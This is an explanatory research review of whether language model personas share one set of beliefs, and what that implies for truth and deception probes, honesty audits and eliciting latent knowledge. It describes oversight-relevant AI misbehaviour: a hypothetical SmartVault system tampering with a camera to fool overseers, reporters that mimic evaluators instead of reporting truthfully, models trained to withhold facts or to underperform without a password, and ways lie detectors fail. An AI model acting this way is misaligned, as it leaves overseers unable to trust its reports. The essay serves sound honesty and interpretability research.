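# Shared or persona-specific beliefs in language models, and what each means for honesty audits and lie detection

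## Personas, truth probes and honesty audits

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a single model can speak as many characters. Each character is a *persona*, with its own traits and professed beliefs. Chat models have a default persona, the *Assistant*, which developers produce by further training and which users meet unless they ask for another. Researchers have built tools meant to detect when a model's output contradicts what the model represents as true, and some of these tools use the numbers inside the model while it runs. Researchers have built and tested these tools mostly on the Assistant.

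A chat model asked about astronomy will answer that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if told to be Aristotle, it will assert the opposite. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) introduces the problem with this example. Someone might tune a detector on the Assistant's answers and then apply it to Aristotle's. If role-play changes only what the model says, its internal state still marks the claim as false and the detector should flag it. If role-play also changes what the model represents as true, the detector will register a sincere statement and let it pass. The detector may also have tracked some habit of the Assistant's rather than truth, in which case its reading of Aristotle means very little.

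A language model's "beliefs" here are what it represents as true, judged by reading its internal state and testing its behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word in the same operational sense and do not claim that a model literally holds beliefs.

### How one model comes to have many speakers

Developers first *pretrain* a model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The people who wrote that text disagreed with one another, so predicting it well depends on working out who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what David knows and Linda does not. The same skill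 lets one pretrained model write as a climate scientist and as a conspiracy theorist who calls climate change a hoax. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to show how far two personas' beliefs can diverge.

A pretrained model can already work as a crude chatbot if one formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets the model write the Assistant's turn. *Post-training* then adjusts the model's parameters to make the Assistant's responses more helpful and accurate. Developers do this with curated example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that follow a written set of principles.

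In the persona selection model, published in February 2026 on the alignment blog of the AI developer Anthropic, Marks and colleagues claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate diverse characters based on those in its training text, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. They also claim that post-training refines the model's version of one character, the Assistant, and that users of the finished product mainly interact with that character.

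The forum copy of *the persona selection model* also states the idea in terms of probability. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas. Each post-training example adds weight to the characters who would have given that response and takes weight from the others. The result is still a distribution, so "the Assistant" refers to a cluster of similar characters, and the context of a conversation can still shift which of them answers.

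Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour this account explains. The possibilities range from a network that has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask to a neutral simulator in which all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters. One of their intermediate cases matters for lie detection. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a version of Alice who pretends not to know, or it might switch to Bob, who really does not know, whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, no persona lies, so a detector that looks for a lying speaker would find nothing, even though the system as a whole is withholding information.

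Measurements give some support to the picture of one favoured character within a larger space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from *gamer* to *oracle*, and averaged the models' internal activity for each role. These averages varied most along a dimension with bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Nearly the same dimensions appeared when they ran the same transcripts through the pretrained version of one of the models, which had no post-training. They conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, tended to pull it away. A model can therefore leave the Assistant persona without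 being asked to, so the Aristotle question matters outside role-play too.

### What a probe reads

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?*, the vector then passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other positions in the text, a second layer processes the result at the token's own position, and both update the vector. This running vector is called the *residual stream*, and its values at a particular layer and token are called *activations*. Much interpretability research assumes that meaningful properties of the text correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and that the further a vector extends along a direction, the more strongly the property is present.

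A *linear probe* tests for one such property. Write h for the activation vector at a chosen layer and token. The probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single number, the offset. To fit the probe by *logistic regression*, one converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and searches for the w and b that bring p close to 1 on examples with the label "true" and close to 0 on examples with the label "false". A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from memorising its examples. The language model itself does not change at any point. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

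*Truth probes* are linear probes that separate true statements from false ones. Later work still uses the data and method from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark assembled short statements that are uncontroversially true or false, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger, along with negated versions. To choose where in the network to train their probes, they took a false statement that Chicago is in Canada, made it true by replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto", and copied activations one at a time from the true run into the false run. Activations at the end of the sentence were among those that shifted the model's output towards "true", so they trained their probes there.

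The probes transferred well across topics. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes had merely learned to recognise probable text. Probable text is often false when the sentence contains "not", because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so the models represented something beyond how probable the text was.

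A probe could classify statements accurately without finding the direction that the model uses. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model's verdict moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it labels true ones. For probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.33 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A simpler direction, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, scored 0.85, though the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well.

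Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of how a truth direction could arise from next-token prediction. If true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will predict the rest of a passage better. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy transformer, which first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. On this account, the model draws on stored facts to make the separation and uses it to predict the current text. It is not obvious how the model should use the separation when the current speaker is reliably wrong.

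Marks and Tegmark's data could not settle that. They used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot distinguish truth from close relatives such as "commonly believed". The difference hardly matters for the Assistant, but it matters a great deal for Aristotle, since the people around him commonly believed that the Sun went round the Earth. They also set aside cases of compliance, such as a request to answer a question incorrectly, and a prompt that tells a model to be Aristotle is close to such a case.

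A truth probe learns from statements labeled true or false and scores the content of a sentence, whereas a *deception probe* learns from honest and deceptive responses on any topic and scores whether the speaker is being deceptive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which fits a logistic regression to the residual stream at the last token of the response, when the model has already given an honest or deceptive answer. Researchers use these terms loosely, though, and Von Klinski and colleagues point out that several published "deception" probes in effect learned to detect lies, because their deceptive examples differed from the honest ones by containing false statements.

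### From a score to a verdict

Researchers usually summarise a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the probe tends to rank cases backwards. To act on a probe's scores, evaluators must also choose a *threshold*, the score above which the probe flags an answer as a lie. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers, so evaluators often fix the share of honest answers they will allow the probe to flag and report how many lies it then catches.

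A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still miss most cases at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of cases; at 1%, it caught 18.9%. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated a deception probe for which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported a detection rate of at least 96% at 1% false alarms. After they corrected a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, the rate fell to 73.2%.

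The distinction between ranking statements and applying a threshold to their scores matters more with personas. If a persona prompt adds the same constant to every score, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUROC, but a threshold chosen on the Assistant will flag too many or too few statements. Sturgeon and colleagues observe a similar effect from formatting. The layout of a chat shifts a probe's absolute scores, so they report differences between groups of statements.

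Formatting can also damage the ranking itself. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a Marks and Tegmark-style probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using answers from the Assistant and from 15 personas who deny established facts, including a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. The probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63. This rose to 0.90 when they retrained it on the same statements placed inside a chat, with activations read at the end of the model's turn. Much of the probe's initial poor performance was therefore due to the chat format rather than the personas.

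### Why the Assistant is the usual test bed

Probes are one tool for several larger goals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means extracting information that a model holds but does not state. *Honesty training* fine-tunes a model to report truthfully on the world or on its own conduct. An *honesty audit* is a structured test of whether a model's statements match its beliefs and whether it discloses what its developers trained it to do.

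How good a lie detector has to be depends on how much an audit relies on it. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a lie detector can be one auditing tool among many, useful even if it picks up general misbehaviour that merely correlates with lying. The strong hope is that an auditor could use it to declare, with at least 95% confidence, that a model does not believe it has some dangerous goal. A detector whose readings depend on which character is speaking might still fulfil the weak hope, but it could hardly fulfil the strong one.

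To test any detector, researchers need cases in which they know that the model has lied. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false, so the tester must first establish what the model believes. The obvious way is to ask the Assistant, because post-training rewards it for accuracy and anyone can check its answers to simple questions. In one of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt is neutral and incorrectly when the prompt hints that the user means harm; the neutral answer shows what the model knows. Cooney and colleagues prompt models to lie about trivia and likewise keep only the questions that a model gets right under a neutral prompt.

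Von Klinski and colleagues make this practice their definition of lying. They sample five answers to each question under a "helpful assistant" prompt and treat a consistent answer as the model's *default belief*. Any statement that contradicts it counts as a lie, even if it fits the persona the model is playing. They justify this on safety grounds, because a user who reads a falsehood is exposed to the same wrong content whatever happened inside the model. That is a sensible rule for what a detector should flag. But as an account of what the model represents as true while it plays Aristotle, it assumes that the default belief carries over to the persona.

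There is also little reason to expect detectors to transfer automatically to new settings. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies produced by open-source models. Outside the training cases, the detectors barely beat a model that was only prompted to look for lies. Cooney and colleagues list the active persona among the factors they leave out of scope. They also concede that some role-play prompts may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, and that its answer would then not be a lie under their definition. Wang and colleagues trained a model to fail at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. They raise the possibility that its beliefs depend on context and that none of them counts as what the model believes in general.

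## Shared beliefs or persona-specific beliefs: what each picture claims

The Aristotle example fits two broad accounts of what a model represents as true while it plays a character. On the *shared-belief picture*, all personas draw on one world model, a single body of information about how things are, and differ only in what they say. On the *persona-specific-belief picture*, what the model represents as true changes with the active persona.

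Informal versions of both pictures appear in online essays. *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* places a layer beneath the characters that lacks their kind of values and simply "reflects the world". *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* presents the persona-specific picture, in which a language model switches between several models of the world. In the essay's example, the model simulates a beginning physics student when given a question from a physics test, and a slightly different character when pushed to talk about heat energy.

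There is also a mixed case, in which the facts are shared but the model keeps track of what each character believes as well. The model already has to do this in the story of Linda and David, where it has to hold information that Linda lacks. Marks and colleagues give another example, in which a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and have written the mistake on purpose, or may believe it too. In the mixed case, the model is like the author who knows better. It holds the right boiling point and, separately, the information that this character has it wrong.

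The mixed case is a version of the shared-belief picture, but it makes probe results harder to interpret. Post-training rewards the Assistant for accuracy, so "this is true" and "the current speaker believes this" apply to almost the same statements whenever the Assistant is speaking. A probe trained on the Assistant could have learned either property, and researchers can't tell which from its training data. The two properties differ clearly only for a speaker like Aristotle, who believed some things that are false.

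Some philosophers doubt that a model as a whole could have beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin discuss *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. If a model defends heliocentrism in one conversation and geocentrism in the next, attributing either belief to the model as a whole predicts its behaviour poorly. Representationalists would also look inside the model for a state with the right content that plays the right part in processing. The shared-belief picture is a claim about such internal states, so inconsistent behaviour across personas does not refute it.

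### Four claims in one

The phrase "one shared world model" runs together four claims that could be true or false independently:

- *The same stored knowledge.* Whichever persona is speaking, the model can draw on the same facts.
- *The same truth direction.* True and false statements separate along one direction in activation space for every persona.
- *The same threshold.* The score that divides true from false for the Assistant also divides them for other personas.
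- *The same link from belief to assertion.* Every persona asserts what the model represents as true as reliably as the Assistant does.

The shared-belief picture depends on the claim about stored knowledge but is incompatible with the claim about assertion, since it holds that what the Aristotle persona says about astronomy differs from what the model represents as true. The persona-specific-belief picture is compatible with the claim about assertion, because the model could represent different things as true when it plays Aristotle, and the persona would then assert those things. The claims about direction and threshold concern how to read the model's internal state, and either could be false on either picture.

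Even the claim that personas share stored knowledge is less certain than it seems. A persona prompt does not change the model's parameters, so in one sense a prompted Aristotle has the same knowledge as the Assistant, but the prompt can affect which parts of that knowledge the model retrieves. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, tested whether GPT-4o makes the same mistakes in answer to different prompts. Its mistakes stayed the same when they changed the wording or the language, but substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often produced inconsistent answers. If a model does not reliably draw on one store of facts when speaking as itself, we can't assume that it does so across personas.

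### Splitting up a probe's score

A little notation makes it easier to see which of these claims a result bears on. It is a bookkeeping device made for this discussion and not a finding from the literature. For a statement s and a persona p, write

score(s, p) = t(s) + a(p) + r(s, p)

Here t(s) is statement s's score when the Assistant is speaking, and a(p) is the average change in score across all statements when persona p speaks instead. r(s, p) is the rest of the change for that particular statement and persona. For the Assistant, a and r are both zero.

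This example uses two statements, "the Earth orbits the Sun" and "the Sun orbits the Earth", and a probe that labels any statement scoring above 0 as true. The numbers below are invented, and the two Aristotle rows show two ways the persona could affect the probe's scores.

| Speaker | "The Earth orbits the Sun" | "The Sun orbits the Earth" | Labels at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | +2 | −2 | true, false |
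| Aristotle, with a = +3 and r = 0 | +2 + 3 = +5 | −2 + 3 = +1 | true, true |
| Aristotle, with a = 0 and r = −3, +3 | +2 − 3 = −1 | −2 + 3 = +1 | false, true |

When only a(p) changes, the original threshold fails but the ranking stays the same, so an evaluator can get every label right again by moving the threshold to 3. When r(s, p) favours the false statement by more than the original gap of 4 points, the false statement scores higher than the true one, the AUROC falls to 0, and no threshold labels both correctly. If r is only −1 for the true statement and +1 for the false one, the scores are +1 and −1, so the order is still correct but the margin is halved.

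The false statement scores +1 in both Aristotle rows, so an auditor who scores only the sentence Aristotle says cannot tell a harmless offset from a reversal. Telling them apart requires scoring other statements while the same persona is active.

The persona-specific-belief picture predicts that r will be large for statements on which Aristotle and the Assistant disagree, and close to zero for those on which they agree. A large a(p) is poor evidence of changed belief, because it raises the score of "two plus two is five" by as much as that of geocentrism. Such a shift could come from something as trivial as the chat format.

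### What failed and successful transfer leave open

If a probe trained on the Assistant fails on Aristotle, the truth direction may have rotated, so the failure alone doesn't show that Aristotle has separate beliefs. Imagine activations with only two dimensions, where true and false statements separate from left to right for the Assistant and from bottom to top for Aristotle. The Assistant's probe measures only left-right position, so it can't separate Aristotle's true and false statements, but a probe retrained on Aristotle's activations would separate them perfectly. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes on fine-tuned models for this reason, after finding a cosine of only about 0.58 between the old and new truth directions in one of them (1 would mean identical directions and 0 perpendicular ones).

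Retraining the probe is also ambiguous, because the evaluator has to choose the labels. An evaluator could train one probe on the Aristotle persona's activations to separate what is true from what is false, and another to separate what Aristotle believed from what he rejected. Both might work, which would show that the activations carry both kinds of information, as the mixed case predicts, but not which kind the model uses when it reasons. Finding that out requires behavioural tests, or changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

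Successful transfer is ambiguous too. If the probe keeps marking geocentrism as false while the model defends it as Aristotle, the model may still believe it is false, or the probe may be tracking a property that does not depend on the persona, such as plausibility or modern consensus. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or the likelihood of a statement appearing, rather than belief. In that case, good transfer across personas would be a sign that the probe was not tracking belief at all.

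### Why one copy of the facts would be cheaper

Probe results are so open to interpretation that it matters whether there is any independent reason to expect personas to share beliefs. The most natural reason concerns how models store information. The version of the argument below is reconstructed from the work of different writers.

1. A model has a limited number of parameters in which to store what it learns.
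2. Most facts help to predict most speakers. A flat-earther and an astronomer disagree about the shape of the Earth but agree on the capital of France and how to boil an egg.
3. One copy of the facts, plus a list of corrections for each speaker, therefore takes much less room than a full copy for each speaker.
4. Training tends to find solutions that save room by reusing what the model already has.
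5. So the personas of a trained model probably draw on one copy.

Suppose a model represents a million facts and a thousand speakers, each mistaken about a thousand of those facts. Storing a separate copy of the facts for each speaker would take a billion entries. Storing one copy with corrections for each speaker would take two million, half for the facts and half for the corrections, which is 500 times fewer.

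*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) comes close to the second premise. It argues against the hypothesis that a language model simulates only a single actor, such as the author of a text, because a highly capable predictor would also have to understand the rest of the world. Marks and colleagues make a claim similar to the fourth premise. They expect deep learning to reuse existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates. However, they make this point about the mechanisms for simulating characters and do not apply it to facts.

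*Conditioning Predictive Models* predicts that a model will simulate the writer's surroundings in more detail than distant parts of the world, because adding detail about distant things improves predictions less and less. The model's inferences about the world would then depend partly on who is writing, even if the underlying store of information were the same.

A more serious problem is that the conclusion fits both pictures. One copy of the knowledge plus corrections takes the same small amount of storage wherever the model applies the corrections. In the shared-belief picture, the model applies them at the end, when it chooses Aristotle's words. In the persona-specific-belief picture, it applies them early and treats geocentrism as true in everything it computes afterwards. The argument supports only the claim about stored knowledge.

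Prediction also rewards a model for keeping track of mistaken speakers. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues makes it possible to calculate the reward. Each training text contains two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that cannot tell which kind of text it is reading has to hedge when it predicts the second fact. If it can tell, and if there are many possible answers, it saves

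H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per prediction. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small as that is, a one-layer transformer trained on texts that were 99% true did learn to mark the difference. Real text offers a similar incentive. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events mentioned in the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if the falsehoods were independent.

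Efficient storage does not guarantee a single linear code for truth either. The toy transformer reproduced its facts almost perfectly after about 1,000 training batches, but a linear truth probe would have failed until about batch 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text. Putting two false sentences before a factual one, instead of two true ones, made the model's probability for the correct answer 4.55 times smaller. They then added the difference between the average "true" and average "false" activations to the model's activations at one layer. This tended to raise the probability again, even after false sentences. The model evidently still had the fact while predicting that an unreliable text would get it wrong, which fits the mixed case best. However, the falsehoods in the toy model are random, and Aristotle's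 are systematic. A model predicts geocentrists' text better by learning what they say than by merely becoming less confident, so training on real text favours storing persona-specific content more strongly than the toy model's training does.

### Truth as a feature of truthful speakers

An earlier hypothesis links truth and personas even more closely. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that a model can learn to tell truth from falsehood by learning about speakers, even though its training text isn't labelled as true or false. Some sources are mostly reliable, and their text shares features, such as a formal style or consistency with certain facts. The model groups these sources into a truthful persona, infers from context whether a text comes from that group, and writes accordingly. On this account, "true" may mean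 something like "what that sort of speaker would say" for the model.

Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers and tested it on factually unrelated questions. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge, while training on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question-answering datasets produced no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to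 59%, well within the margin of error, but untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic equations to test whether the grouping of speakers mattered. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning of op was addition and the false one subtraction, op(3, 2) would correctly equal 5 and incorrectly equal 1. Each equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. In one dataset, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another, every agent was truthful about some operators and untruthful about the rest. The researchers trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, then tested them on the other half. The probes performed better, and their performance varied less,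 when the data contained a consistently truthful group.

A further test used an agent who was truthful about three operators in the training data and never used the fourth. When the data included a truthful group, the model predicted that this agent would be truthful about the fourth operator too. Without such a group, it predicted the false answer, because the most similar agent in the data had got that operator wrong. The data still contained true answers for every operator, from one agent or another, but nothing connected them, so the model stored the answers without a general distinction between true and false.

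Joshi and colleagues caution that their arithmetic agents came with explicit names, whereas a real model has to infer who is writing. They also do not know which features link the members of the truthful group in real models, or whether those features are superficial. Style cannot be the whole explanation, because a truth direction emerged from the toy texts of Ravfogel and colleagues, which contain no stylistic cues.

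If truth probes partly detect whether a speaker sounds reliable, the effect should appear mostly in a(p), because it would raise or lower the scores of everything that speaker says. For example, Aristotle, who writes as a learned authority, might score high even on his errors, while a ranting conspiracy theorist might score low even when he gives the correct date. Neither score would indicate what the model represents as true while playing that speaker.

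### Whether personas share preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, directly tested whether personas share machinery, though for preferences rather than beliefs. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. From these choices over a pool of 6,000 tasks, they calculated a *utility* for each task, which is higher the more readily the model picks it. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations at the end of each task prompt. They used no persona prompt, so the choices were the Assistant's. On tasks held back from training, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, where 1 is perfect.

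To test for sharing, Gilg and colleagues applied the Gemma probe to six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross. A probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would still correlate with the utilities of any persona with similar preferences, so they used the correlation between the two personas' utilities as a baseline. For Kross that baseline was −0.146, since he tends to like what the Assistant dislikes. The Assistant's probe, applied to activations from the Kross persona, correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.243. The probe correlation exceeded the baseline for all 42 ordered pairings of the seven personas.

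The direction also affected the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that the model chose the first task went from about 5% at one extreme to 95% at the other, averaged over the six personas. They could even make Kross choose benign tasks.

The sharing is partial, however. The average correlation across pairings was about 0.44, roughly half of what the Assistant's probe achieved on the Assistant. Each probe's predictions also leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. The errors did not lean towards the Assistant more than towards several other personas, so there was no sign that the other personas were masks over a hidden Assistant. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the preference representation "largely shared across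 personas", but the revised paper claims only that some preference information transfers.

Sharing disappeared almost entirely for one fine-tuned persona. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist and found correlations of −0.10 and +0.05 when they swapped probes between the sadist and the Assistant. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe beat the baseline on all eleven fine-tuned characters they tested. They suggest that model size may be one factor, because a smaller model may compress its personas' preferences into a shared space while a larger one keeps them more separate. If that also holds for facts, the storage argument gets weaker as models grow, because it depends on storage space being scarce.

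These results also complicate the evidence on rotated directions. Probes trained on different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, yet they predicted other personas' preferences far better than the baseline. Gilg and colleagues warn against inferring separate features from a low cosine, since many different sets of weights can read the same information from a large network. A large angle between two truth probes is therefore weak evidence that anything in the model has changed. Testing each probe on the other persona's activations is more informative.

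Preferences are only an analogy for beliefs, because there is no persona-independent answer to which task is better. A probe that reports Kross's tastes when Kross is active is working correctly, and personas can share a direction for "good in the eyes of the current speaker" while having different preferences. The equivalent for beliefs would be a shared direction for "true in the eyes of the current speaker". That is the persona-specific picture, and a probe trained on the Assistant that transferred in this way would report Aristotle's opinion of the heavens, instead of the facts, when the model plays Aristotle. Both pictures are compatible with a shared direction, so finding one for preferences does not favour shared beliefs.

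On Gemma, the preference direction separated true from false statements by about 1.9 standard deviations, although Gilg and colleagues had not trained it to do so. They used only statements that the model answered correctly as the Assistant. When the prompt told the model that it was a compulsive liar, the separation reversed to −1.84. The reversal may reflect what the character would like to say, or just the wording of the prompt, since a probe on a separate text-embedding model also reversed when the prompt demanded lies. It need not mean that the model represented the false statements as true, because a liar has to track the truth to avoid it. An auditor who mistook this direction for a truth direction would conclude that the model believed the false statements when it played the liar.

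## Eliciting latent knowledge from an untruthful character

Probing is one way to find out what a model represents as true. Another is to train the model to answer questions about what it knows. As with probing, it is unclear whether the answers follow the facts or what somebody thinks the facts are.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, even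 though nobody watching the video could see it.

To get at this information, developers could attach a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". They would train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both answer correctly whenever people can judge correctly. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

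Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a proof. They use the term *evaluation simulator* because the feedback might come from an automated checker instead of a person. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training may produce the evaluation simulator. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not certain, for any honesty training that judges a model only by its answers. It does not cover methods that also look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability tools as future work.

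Personas add a third possibility, a *character reporter* that answers with whatever the current character believes. The table compares the three, assuming the model represents the Earth as orbiting the Sun whichever character is speaking.

| Speaker and question | Direct translator | Human simulator | Character reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: "Is Paris the capital of France?" | yes | yes | yes |
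| Assistant: "Is the diamond still there?", after undetectable tampering | no | yes | no |
| Aristotle: "Does the Sun orbit the Earth?" | no | no | yes |

The Assistant's checkable answers are all cases like the one about Paris, so training on them can't distinguish between these reporters. If beliefs are persona-specific, the direct translator would also answer "yes" for Aristotle, making it identical to the character reporter. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world, given what the system observes. If each persona has a different model of the world, applying this definition requires choosing which persona's model to use.

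### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a test in which a character's answer differs from the truth in a controlled way. They fine-tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 tasks with two possible answers, which produced 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob".

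Bob's mistakes follow rules. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if it equals the true one with its first digit raised by one, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. He places a city in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero, which confuses north with east. When judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he answers "contradict" if the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

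Mallen and colleagues compared seven kinds of linear probe. Three used the activations at the last token of the prompt: logistic regression, the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations (difference-in-means), and linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for how activations vary around those averages. The other four used activations from *contrast pairs*, in which the same question appears once with each possible answer. Two of these were versions of logistic regression and difference-in-means, and the other two were trained almost entirely without labels.

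Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. With Alice, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either, but the two differ with Bob. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means that a probe still ranks answers by their truth, and 0 means that it ranks them by Bob's opinions. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which each probe came close to its best performance on the training distribution.

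To summarise the results, they calculated how much of the gap between Bob's knowledge and Alice's a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct labels with Alice in the prompt, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's labels with Bob in the prompt. Averaged over models and tasks, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 89% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.85.

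Mallen and colleagues also ran a harder test, closer to the SmartVault, where people can check only the simple cases. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same type of probe did best again, with an average AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. The share recovered varied widely by task, with 92% for hemispheres but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. For two other tasks the percentages mean very little, because the floor and ceiling were almost equal.

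Very little of the shortfall came from missing information, because the truth was almost as easy to read with Bob in the prompt as with Alice, given the correct labels. When Mallen and colleagues used those labels to retrain a logistic regression on Bob's prompts, it scored about 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice.

Before running the experiments, they had considered three hypotheses:

- *Context-dependent knowledge.* A character's knowledge is readable only when that character is present.
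- *Context-independent knowledge.* Every character's knowledge is readable all the time.
- *The chameleon hypothesis.* Only the truth, or the view of some typical character, is present throughout, and the model adjusts its output to suit the speaker.

The chameleon hypothesis is close to the shared-belief picture, and context-independent knowledge is the mixed case. Probes trained on Alice's prompts transfer to Bob's, which is evidence against context-dependent knowledge in these models. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's labels and applied them to Alice's prompts. These probes did not switch to tracking the model's output either. Bob's answers could evidently still be read to some extent while the model answered as Alice, which favours the mixed case.

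### Replications and anomaly detection

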